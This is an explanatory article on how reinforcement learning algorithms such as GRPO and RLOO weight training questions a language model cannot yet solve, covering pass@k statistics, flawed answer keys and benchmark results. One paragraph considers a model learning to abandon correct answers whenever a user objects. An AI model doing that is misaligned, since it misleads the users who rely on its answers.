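# Training on questions a model cannot yet answer: how much reward weight they should carry

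## What it means for a question to be beyond a model's ability

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Its developers then train it on a smaller set of tasks, such as mathematics problems, programming exercises and user requests, to make its answers correct more often or more useful. Nearly every such set contains questions that the model never answers correctly, and the developers have to decide how much weight to give them. They can treat these questions like the rest, drop them, give them more weight on the theory that the model has the most to learn from them, or replace them with easier ones. The right choice depends on why the model fails, and repeated failures are poor evidence of the reason.

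### Two ways of training on a question

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, each training step begins with the model writing a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A checker, typically a small program that compares the final result with an answer key or runs submitted code against tests, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. The model is never given a correct solution, so it can improve only through differences among its own attempts.

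Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, scores each answer against the mean and spread of its group. If every answer in the group is wrong, none scores higher than another. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains that the reward part of the update then vanishes, leaving only the term that holds the model close to its starting version.

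Preference training uses comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another model, picks the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *REIN* that both methods judge only the finished answer and give no guidance on the reasoning behind it. For hard questions, it matters more that every pair has a preferred answer, even if that answer is only the less bad of two wrong ones. The preferred answer may also come from a person or a stronger model, so training can push the model towards something it would never have written. A question that yields no reward-driven update under GRPO can therefore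 yield a substantial one in preference training.

### Success rate and pass@k

A question's success rate is the probability that a single answer sampled from the current model is correct. Researchers cannot observe this rate directly, so they estimate it by sampling several answers and taking the share that the checker marks correct.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model's success rate on a question is p, k independent answers all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even with a success rate of 1%, pass@8 is about 8%, pass@64 about 47% and pass@512 over 99%. Averaging pass@k over a set of questions gives the expected share of the set that the model solves within k attempts.

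Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measure where a model's ability ends using pass@k with a large k. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, across several model families and in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Given enough attempts, the trained models solved no more problems than the models they started from. Training had mostly raised success rates on problems from low to between 90% and 100%. Where the starting model's success rate was zero, the trained model failed too. The paper limits this conclusion to the training methods current among open-source developers in 2025. But if something similar holds generally, the difference between a success rate of zero and one of half a percent matters a great deal, because reinforcement learning has correct answers to reward only in the second case.

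A question is *unsolved* if every answer sampled so far was wrong. It is *beyond the model's ability* if the model's true success rate on it is zero, or too low for the model to produce a correct answer within the number of samples that can be drawn.

### Four kinds of unsolved question

Some unsolved questions are merely hard. Suppose the model's success rate on a problem is 3%. Eight attempts will then all fail 78% of the time, and the problem will look hopeless in most groups although the model can solve it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* contains a direct illustration. Its experimenters took problems that a model had failed eight times out of eight and trained on them one at a time. On one that they present as representative, the reward climbed to a high level, which could not have happened if the checker had never accepted an answer. (Whether the accepted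 answers rested on sound reasoning is another matter, and the paper has doubts.)

Other questions need a fact or a method that the model lacks. More attempts do not help here, and Huang and colleagues argue that more reasoning only makes an unsupported guess look better justified. An October 2025 comparison comes close to isolating this kind of failure, using FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems, including only one that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, with half as many runs, solved 14 problems that nothing else in the comparison had solved. It was the only system with a web search tool, which Epoch considers the salient explanation. The systems differed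 in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but repeated attempts had nearly stopped helping while access to outside information helped considerably. Yue and colleagues similarly report that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, extended the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not.

Other questions have no answer, or no single answer, because the writer left something out. Whether an answer exists can depend on how one ambiguous phrase is read. One example from Huang and colleagues asks for the unique three-digit integer that "is twice the sum of its digits cubed", and their model replies that it does not know. If the writer meant to cube each digit and then add, the answer is 702, since 2 × (343 + 0 + 8) = 702. If the writer meant to add the digits and then cube the sum, no three-digit number works,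 and a model that settles on this reading won't find an answer however long it searches.

Finally, the question may be fine but the answer key wrong. This is worse than having no answer, because the checker then gives 0 to a correct solution and 1 to an error that happens to match the key. Even carefully made datasets can have such errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 of the 350 problems and removing 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how such errors can make a problem look too hard for models. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in its grader for one problem in the hardest tier. Regrading old runs showed that five model configurations had solved the problem but received no credit. Another problem was misstated.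 Epoch fixed it and re-ran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two of them solved the corrected version.

All four kinds of question appear in the training data as a row of zeros. They differ in what would end the failures: more attempts, new information, a rewritten question or a corrected key. Extra weight on the question provides none of these. At best, it increases how much the model learns from a correct answer it produces anyway. That helps somewhat when the question is merely hard, but not when it is impossible, and extra weight does harm when the key is wrong.

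### How little eight failures show

The common practice is to draw one group of answers and call the question too hard if all of them fail. How strong is that evidence? Suppose the true success rate is p and the model produces K wrong answers in a row. The probability of this is (1 − p)^K. Count a value of p as compatible with the observation, at 95% confidence, if it would produce K straight failures at least 5% of the time. Then

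(1 − p)^K ≥ 0.05

1 − p ≥ 0.05^(1/K)

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

For K = 8, the eighth root of 0.05 is about 0.688, so the success rate could be as high as 31.2%. For K = 512, the root is about 0.9942, and the limit drops to roughly 0.6%. When K is large, the limit is close to 3 divided by K, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Huang and colleagues derive the same bound and give its values for 8 to 64 samples. The last row and the right-hand column below follow from the same arithmetic.

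| Samples, all wrong | Highest success rate compatible at 95% | Chance of this result if the true success rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 43% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 19% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 3.4% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| 512 | 0.6% | practically zero |

A question that the model gets right three times in ten can thus be grouped with questions that have no answer. The 31% figure is an upper limit, and most questions in the group will have much lower success rates, though how many are near the limit depends on the set. But the problem remains at more typical success rates. The right-hand column shows that out of 1,000 questions with a success rate of 10%, the model will fail all eight attempts on about 430.

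Huang and colleagues measured how often such a label was right. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it was accurate for 84.2% of questions with 8 samples and 89.7% with 16. On MATH, a set of competition problems, where more questions lie near the edge of the model's ability, it was accurate for 79.5% and 85.3%. As a reference, they count a question as "truly beyond" the model if all 64 samples fail, but by their own formula the model's success rate on such a question could still be as high as 4.6%. They acknowledge this and describe the label as an estimate for one model under one sampling budget.

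Sampling more answers is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* drew 512 answers per question from a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to find the MATH questions it got right every time or wrong every time. Doing the same for 10,000 questions means generating and checking over five million answers before training starts. Even 512 failures cannot rule out a success rate of half a percent, which is high enough to matter over a long run. If training returns to the question 100 times and samples eight answers each time, that rate would produce four correct answers on average.

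### A boundary that moves

The success rate, treated as fixed so far, depends on the model, its tools and the limit on the length of its answers, and training is meant to change it. A label from the start of a run may therefore be out of date by the middle. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* sorts its questions once, by the untrained model's performance, while Huang and colleagues recompute the label from each new group of 16.

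Which questions are beyond a model's ability can change drastically between generations. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, dates from July 2025 and originally had 50 problems, of which Epoch AI kept 48 private for testing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes them as research-level problems that can take experts weeks. Grok 4 scored 2% that month, although network errors affected 8 of its 48 attempts and probably lowered its score. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, by which time all models together had solved 17 of the 48 problems, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for that model. A few days later, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026)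 that Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

The comparison is imperfect. The 98% is OpenAI's own figure for the corrected set of 43 problems, and in November 2025 Epoch increased the permitted length of a model's work tenfold. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to 28 of the original 48 test problems and their solutions, though this gave no visible advantage to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones Epoch held back. None of these reservations comes close to explaining a rise from 2% to 98% in fourteen months. The Tier 4 problems were beyond the language models of July 2025, but discarding them then would have removed problems that models could solve little more than a year later.

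Models are now tested on questions that even the people setting them cannot answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a proof. Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Nobody yet knows whether solving the remaining conjectures requires more attempts or a new idea, or whether they can be solved at all.

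### Two worries

One worry about training on unsolved questions is that they will dominate the training objective, so that most of the effort goes into questions the model cannot learn from. Whether this happens depends on the algorithm. Under GRPO, all-wrong groups contribute no reward signal, however many there are, though they may still waste computation. The rare group with one lucky answer does contribute a signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* found that two Qwen models did better when trained on only the easy and medium questions than on the full set, and suggests that the hard questions dilute the useful signal. Dilution is a milder problem than domination, but it is also a reason for caution about training on hard questions.

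The other worry is that the model could learn to change its answer whenever a user objects, even when the answer was right. On a question beyond its ability, the first answer is almost always wrong, so changing it loses practically no reward and occasionally gains some. The habit could form if training includes many conversations in which someone objects to a wrong answer and the reward depends on the final answer. So far this is only an argument about incentives, but there is related evidence from models that review their own work with no user involved. Huang and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models sometimes overturn correct answers. In their own experiments, going from one round of built-in review to three lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 85.0% to 77.9%, partly because the model declined to answer more often.

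## The weight standard reinforcement learning gives hard questions

In GRPO, a group of answers that are all wrong produces no reward signal, while a group with one right answer among eight produces a fairly strong one. The same question can yield either kind of group by chance, so calculating how much a hard question contributes over a training run means working out the update for one group and then averaging over many. The algebra is short when rewards are 1 and 0.

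### From rewards to effective weights

The gradient of a sampled answer's log-probability is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. The algorithms below all multiply this gradient by the answer's advantage and average the results over the G answers in the group. They differ only in how they compute the advantage. Suppose k of the G answers are right, and let q = k/G be their share. Let U be the average gradient of the right answers and V the average gradient of the wrong ones.

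REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, in its simplest form uses the reward itself as the advantage. Wrong answers have a reward of 0 and drop out, so the update is

q × U

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts from each reward a baseline, namely the average reward of the other answers in the group. The advantage of a right answer is then 1 − (k − 1)/(G − 1) = (G − k)/(G − 1), and that of a wrong answer is −k/(G − 1). Adding up k right answers and G − k wrong ones and dividing by G gives

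G/(G − 1) × q(1 − q) × (U − V)

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the answer being scored. Compared with RLOO, this only removes the factor G/(G − 1), so the two methods weight questions identically up to a constant that adjusting the learning rate can offset.

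GRPO subtracts the same average and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 1 and 0, that standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the update becomes

√(q(1 − q)) × (U − V)

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derive all these expressions and call the factors multiplying the directions "effective gradient weights". In a very large group, q nearly equals the success rate p, so the weights depend only on p.

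| Success rate p | REINFORCE: p (multiplies U only) | RLOO and Dr. GRPO: p(1 − p) | GRPO: √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

REINFORCE doesn't favour easy questions, although its column makes it look that way. The gradient ∇p points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. On average, p × U equals ∇p. The wrong answers lose whatever probability the right answers gain, so (1 − p) × V equals −∇p. U − V is therefore ∇p divided by p(1 − p), and RLOO's average update is ∇p, the same as REINFORCE's. RLOO's update is less noisy, partly because it also uses the wrong answers.

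Constant factors don't matter, so only comparisons between rows of the same column are meaningful. A question with a 1% success rate gets about 4% of the weight of a question with a 50% success rate under RLOO, and about 20% under GRPO. Relative to questions of middling difficulty, GRPO therefore gives hard questions more weight than RLOO does, but still less than the middling questions get, which is why two seemingly opposed descriptions of it are both correct. Liu and colleagues criticize GRPO for a "question-level difficulty bias" because dividing by the spread gives very hard and very easy questions extra weight. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, group GRPO with the algorithms that give less weight to very hard and very easy questions.

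Every weight in the top row is zero. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm will make training progress.

### A group of eight

If GRPO samples eight answers to a hard question and all are wrong, every reward equals the average and all eight advantages are 0. (The standard deviation is 0 as well, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

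Now suppose one of the eight answers is right. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. If four had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1.

When one answer in eight is right, dividing by the spread gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each right answer in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, concludes that dividing by the spread gives nearly unanimous groups larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is not true of the group as a whole. The average size of the advantages, ignoring their sign, is 0.66 when one answer in eight is right and 1 when four are, and the group's effective weight is 0.33 compared with 0.5. The total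 push is therefore weaker than in an evenly split group, but half of it goes to the one right answer.

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a lone right answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.875. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that dropping the division shrinks a lone right answer's advantage nearly threefold in a group of eight and up to about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. In an evenly split group, the advantage shrinks only twofold at any group size, so whether to divide matters more for hard questions as groups grow.

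The original GRPO formula also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, which matters when most answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues note that long wrong answers then receive a smaller penalty per token (a word or part of a word) than short ones. Dr. GRPO removes this division too. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with each algorithm, Dr. GRPO led to much shorter wrong answers. But because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the spread.

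### How often a hard question contributes

All G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that produces a signal under RLOO, Dr. GRPO or GRPO, is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that this is close to G × p when p is small.

The weights in the earlier table assume a very large group. In smaller groups, they also depend on the chance that the group is mixed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact average weight for a group of any size G. It is the average of √(k(G − k))/G over every possible number k of right answers, weighted by the probability of each k. For groups of eight, the formulas give the following:

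| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Average GRPO weight, G = 8 | GRPO weight in a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.026 | 0.0995 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.21 | 0.3 |

A question with a 1% success rate thus contributes nothing in about 92% of groups. In nearly all the others, exactly one answer is right and gets the full advantage of +2.65. The question's influence is concentrated in these few groups, while a question with a 50% success rate contributes in almost every group.

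The table also shows that in groups of eight, GRPO favours hard questions much less than the large-group formula predicts. At a success rate of 1%, the average weight is only about a quarter of its large-group value. That is 5.6% of the weight of an even question, compared with 4.0% under RLOO. GRPO therefore gives such a question 1.4 times the relative weight that RLOO does, rather than the five times given by the large-group formula. This is because almost every mixed group at this success rate has k = 1 and hence the same weight, so the average rises in proportion to p, as it does under RLOO. Bay and Yearick calculate that coming within 5% of the large-group weight takes 11 answers for an even question, 36 for a question with a 10% success rate, and 69 for one with a 5% success rate.

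Bay and Yearick also apply the formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, estimated from 64 answers per problem. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce what they call a silent group, in which the answers are all right or all wrong. The share falls to 32% with groups of 16 and 17% with groups of 64. Many of these problems are easy ones that the model always gets right. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards both kinds of silent group and samples replacements. Bay and Yearick describe 11.2% of the problems as silent at any group size. That claim is too strong for the 4.0% that Llama never solved, because 64 failures do not prove a success rate of zero, and a larger group might well include a right answer.

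The extra weight on extreme questions is correspondingly modest in practice. On Big-Math, in the large-group limit, GRPO would put 24.7% of its total weight on questions with success rates below 10% or above 90%, against 13.9% for Dr. GRPO. In a simulated run with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick measured 17.0% against 14.3%. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the questions reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Some of that gap may just be speed, because at an equal learning rate GRPO also takes larger steps on every question. The simulation also gave each question its own single parameter, so progress on one question could not help or hurt another, whereas in a language model it can.

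### Why a bigger reward changes nothing under GRPO

Under GRPO, raising the reward for solving a hard question from 1 to 10 doesn't make the model learn more from it. With one right answer in eight, the average reward becomes 1.25 and the standard deviation 3.31, so the right answer's advantage is (10 − 1.25)/3.31 = 2.65, the same as with a reward of 1. Multiplying all rewards for a question by a positive constant c multiplies both their distances from the average and their standard deviation by c, so c cancels in the division. The tiny constant in the denominator makes the cancellation slightly inexact, but this matters only if the rewards are tiny.

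Adding a constant to every reward also has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. Some developers give wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, but the model still doesn't learn from a group of eight wrong answers, because every reward equals the average.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that when a group has only two answers, dividing by the spread of their rewards preserves only which reward is larger. Partial-credit rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore lead to the same advantages, +1 and −1, as rewards of 1 and 0.

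Under RLOO and Dr. GRPO, by contrast, multiplying a question's reward by ten also multiplies the advantages in a mixed group by ten. Roughly the same happens in algorithms that divide by the spread of the whole batch of questions, which Liu and colleagues describe as the more usual practice in reinforcement learning. Because all questions share one divisor, a question with larger rewards keeps most of its extra weight.

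Under GRPO, a developer can apply the weight to the advantage after the division. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) does this with a factor that depends on the share of right answers in the group, and leaves the rewards unchanged. Heckel and colleagues replace the division, setting the advantage to w(q) × (r − q), where r is the reward and w is any function the developer chooses. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe such a change as a single line of code, placed before the clipping step that limits how far one update can move the model.

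The developer can also change how often the question comes up. Kimi 1.5, a 2025 model, was trained on questions sampled in proportion to their failure rate, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues treat as equivalent to multiplying the GRPO update by that rate. The two methods are equivalent on average but behave differently on questions the model rarely solves. With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, tripling the advantage leaves the chance of any signal at 7.7% but makes that signal three times as strong. Sampling three groups instead raises the chance that at least one contains both right and wrong answers to 21%, and leaves each signal at its normal strength. This makes the updates less erratic but takes three times as much computation.

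### What each weighting maximizes

Choosing a weight also amounts to choosing what training maximizes. The argument, which Davis and Recht and Thrampoulidis and colleagues published independently in October 2025, starts from the earlier result that U − V averages to ∇p/(p(1 − p)). GRPO multiplies U − V by √(p(1 − p)), so for large groups its update is

∇p/√(p(1 − p))

The slope of the function 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so by the chain rule GRPO's update is the direction that raises 2 arcsin √p fastest, averaged over the questions. REINFORCE and RLOO have the update ∇p, so they maximize the average success rate. Davis and Recht also cover rejection sampling, an older method that trains only on the right answers and weights them equally however few there are. Its update is U, or ∇p/p, so its objective is close to log p.

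These functions all rise with p, so a higher success rate on any single question is better under all of them. They differ in how much weight they give to gains on different questions. Suppose one training run would raise a question from 50% to 60%, and another would raise a different question from 1% to 10%. By average success rate, the first run is better, with a gain of 10 percentage points against 9. By 2 arcsin √p, the second is better, with a gain of 0.44 against 0.20. With the exact function that Davis and Recht derive for finite groups, the second run is still better for groups of eight, but the gains are about 0.22 and 0.19. Switching from RLOO to GRPO therefore gives progress on hard questions more weight relative to progress on moderately difficult ones, though not much more when groups are small.

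GRPO's effective weight is zero at p = 0 even though the slope of 2 arcsin √p is infinite there. Near zero, ∇p shrinks in proportion to p while the slope grows only like 1/√p, so their product goes to zero. The first small gain in p on an unsolved question raises the function steeply, but the samples contain almost no information about how to make that gain.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the other functions to the plain success rate. They point out that if a model could reach 100% on every question, the choice of function would affect the course of training but not the final result. That condition is demanding, however. When a run ends with many questions still unsolved, the weighting can affect which ones the model has solved.

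One statistical point in favour of the arcsine is that applying it to the observed share of right answers gives a value with about the same sampling noise whatever the true success rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues mention this property but leave open whether it makes training more stable. They also stress that their account describes large groups and a single update per batch of answers. With small groups the estimate of p is noisy, and with several updates per batch clipping has effects the account leaves out.

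Heckel and colleagues offer a more direct defence. In their model, the success rate p on a question grows at a speed proportional to p(1 − p) × w(p), where w(p) is the factor multiplying ∇p. If the total of w(p) over the range of success rates is held fixed, GRPO's weighting, 1/√(p(1 − p)), gets from a low success rate to a high one in the fewest updates. But if the total effective weight, p(1 − p) × w(p), is held fixed instead, the same calculation favours giving every success rate equal effective weight. The defence also ignores the compute needed to sample answers. When Heckel and colleagues include it, the best weighting shifts towards hard questions.

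Experiments have also not settled whether GRPO's division helps. Thrampoulidis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that found RLOO competitive with GRPO, and they report that the main benefit seems to come from subtracting the average, which both algorithms do.

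## Giving hard questions more weight

Under GRPO and RLOO, a question that the model solves once in a hundred attempts gets less weight than one it solves half the time, and a question gets no weight when every attempt in its group is wrong. Some researchers think this makes training worse, because practising on questions the model can already solve may lower its chance of solving the rest. If so, giving hard questions more weight would protect abilities that ordinary training weakens.

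### How training on one question can hurt another

All questions share the model's parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of every other answer to every other question. For a small learning rate η, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, approximate the change in another answer's log-probability as

η × K × A

Here A is the advantage of the answer in the training batch, and K is the dot product of the two answers' gradients, which is positive if they point in broadly the same direction. If A is positive and K is negative, rewarding the answer in the batch makes the other answer less likely. The other answer also becomes less likely if A is negative and K is positive, for instance when a correct solution resembles a wrong one that training has just penalized.

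Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. During training, correct solutions that the original model had written became steadily less likely. Average pass@1 on four benchmarks rose, but after about 300 steps pass@256 fell below the original model's and kept falling.

The falling probabilities are weaker evidence than they look, because a model can become less likely to produce particular written solutions and still solve the same questions another way. Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run and found that stronger interference was correlated with a larger drop in pass@128. But both change steadily during training, so they would be somewhat correlated even if neither caused the other.

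A maze experiment by Plyusov and colleagues gives cleaner evidence because they counted only one route through each maze as correct, so the model had no alternative solutions to lose. Its pass@k at large k still fell under GRPO, so it must have got worse at some mazes while improving on others.

The interference probably harms performance on hard questions most, because the model rarely samples a right answer to them and so little in training counteracts it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Nguyen and colleagues found that success rates rose mainly where the original model already gave correct solutions a high probability, and fell mainly where that probability was low. In their example, Qwen2.5-Math can solve a problem by writing code or by reasoning in prose. Prose worked better on the training questions, so training moved the model towards prose everywhere, including on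 the Minerva benchmark, where code had worked better.

SELF trains only on questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong, and adds a penalty for forgetting what the original model used to write. Given many attempts per question, SELF beat GRPO in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks, and it also beat the original model in nine. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Minerva, pass@256 was 66.9% before training, 60.7% after GRPO and 71.7% after SELF, while pass@1 was about 30% after either method. Because SELF changes both the choice of questions and the penalty, these results can't show how much each contributed. The selection rule also includes many questions the model often answers correctly, since a model can get a question right 40% of the time even when its most probable answer is wrong.

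### Training only on questions with no observed success

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, make the argument in terms of pass@k. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a small rise in the success rate p increases it by

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

times that rise. With k = 256, this factor is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. If one right answer in eight really meant a success rate of 1/8, further training on that question could add practically nothing to pass@256. It could still do harm elsewhere.

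To test this, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight answers to each. In one version, only the groups of eight with no right answers contributed to the updates. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on both benchmarks in the comparison. Versions that used only groups with one, four or eight right answers did progressively worse. These results appear in a chart and come from a single run of each method.

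This is good evidence for training on hard questions, but not for training on questions beyond the model's ability. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model can easily fail a question on all eight attempts even if its pass@256 on that question is over 99.999%. The model could probably have answered many of the questions in the all-wrong groups if it had been given more attempts.

They also tracked 976 benchmark questions during ordinary training. The original model had solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts. By the end of training, the model no longer solved 152 of these, but it solved 38 of the other 265. The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. The original model had solved 32 of the lost questions at least five times each, but the trained model solved only three of the gained questions that often. If a question's success rate had not changed and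 the two evaluations produced five correct answers in total, all five would fall in the later evaluation about 3% of the time, so a few such cases among hundreds of questions could be luck. The 38 gains therefore only slightly weaken the finding of Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning adds no newly solvable problems.

Bayesian Boundary Gating, the method Chen and colleagues recommend, is less extreme than training only on all-wrong groups. It starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, then averages the pass@k factor over the rates that remain plausible after eight answers. With k = 16, the average after eight failures is 16 × 9/24 = 6. After one success it is 2.1, and after four it is close enough to zero that the method skips the question. When the weights for all possible results are added up, all-wrong groups account for about two thirds of the total and groups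 with one right answer for 23%.

The table compares this with two simpler versions. The baseline gives right answers 0.3 times the weight of wrong ones. The middle column shows the same baseline without the questions that had at least six right answers out of eight. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Benchmark | Original model | Baseline | Baseline without easy questions | Boundary Gating |
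|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 73.6 / 96.0 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, skipping the easy questions recovers most of the lost pass@256. Boundary Gating recovers a little more and roughly matches the original model. Its one large gain is on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, so ten percentage points equal three questions.

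### Weightings that push even when every answer is wrong

Heckel and colleagues change the weighting itself. They propose three choices of w, the function in their advantage w(q) × (r − q), that favour hard questions:

- Linear-R uses w = 1/q, which gives an effective weight of 1 − q.
- Sqrt-R uses w = 1/(q√(1 − q)), which gives an effective weight of √(1 − q).
- Plateau-R keeps the effective weight at 1/2 as long as fewer than half the answers are right, and otherwise matches GRPO.

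For groups of eight, the formulas give these advantages:

| Right answers | GRPO | Linear-R | Sqrt-R | Plateau-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | all 0 | all −1 | all −1 | all −0.5 |
| 1 of 8 | right +2.65, wrong −0.38 | right +7, wrong −1 | right +7.48, wrong −1.07 | right +4, wrong −0.57 |
| 4 of 8 | right +1, wrong −1 | right +1, wrong −1 | right +1.41, wrong −1.41 | right +1, wrong −1 |

The first row follows from how w behaves near zero. Under Linear-R, a wrong answer has the advantage (1/q) × (0 − q) = −1 at every positive value of q, because the q's cancel. Heckel and colleagues keep the value −1 at q = 0, where the formula is undefined. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the advantages add up to zero, so the update moves probability from wrong answers to right ones. In an all-wrong group, every advantage is negative, so the update lowers the probability of whatever the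 model wrote.

### What pushing down wrong answers can teach

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a question: A with a probability of 70%, B with 29% and C with 1%. Only C is right. The model turns a score for each answer into these probabilities. One update with an advantage of −1 and a learning rate of 1 changes the scores as follows:

| Sampled answer | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Change in C's score |
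|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| B | +0.70 | −0.71 | +0.01 |
| Average over wrong answers | −0.007 | −0.003 | +0.01 |

Pushing down B mostly helps A, the model's most probable wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe this pattern: when the right answer is improbable, penalizing a wrong one mainly raises the most probable alternatives, whether or not they are right. Over many samples, the pushes on A and B nearly cancel, leaving C a small average gain proportional to its probability. If C's probability were zero, the average change would be zero for every answer, and all-wrong groups would add only noise.

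A language model's answers share words and methods, so an update can have wider effects than in this example. Penalizing a mistake that recurs across many questions, such as breaking a rule of the task, could make it rarer everywhere. Moving probability away from a few frequent mistakes could also make the model's attempts more varied, which may be why training on all-wrong groups raised pass@256. But a reward of 0 doesn't identify the right answer, so it can't supply a missing fact or method. If the answer key is wrong, the update also makes correct solutions less likely, whereas GRPO ignores the group if the checker rejects every answer.

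### Why sampling costs favour hard questions

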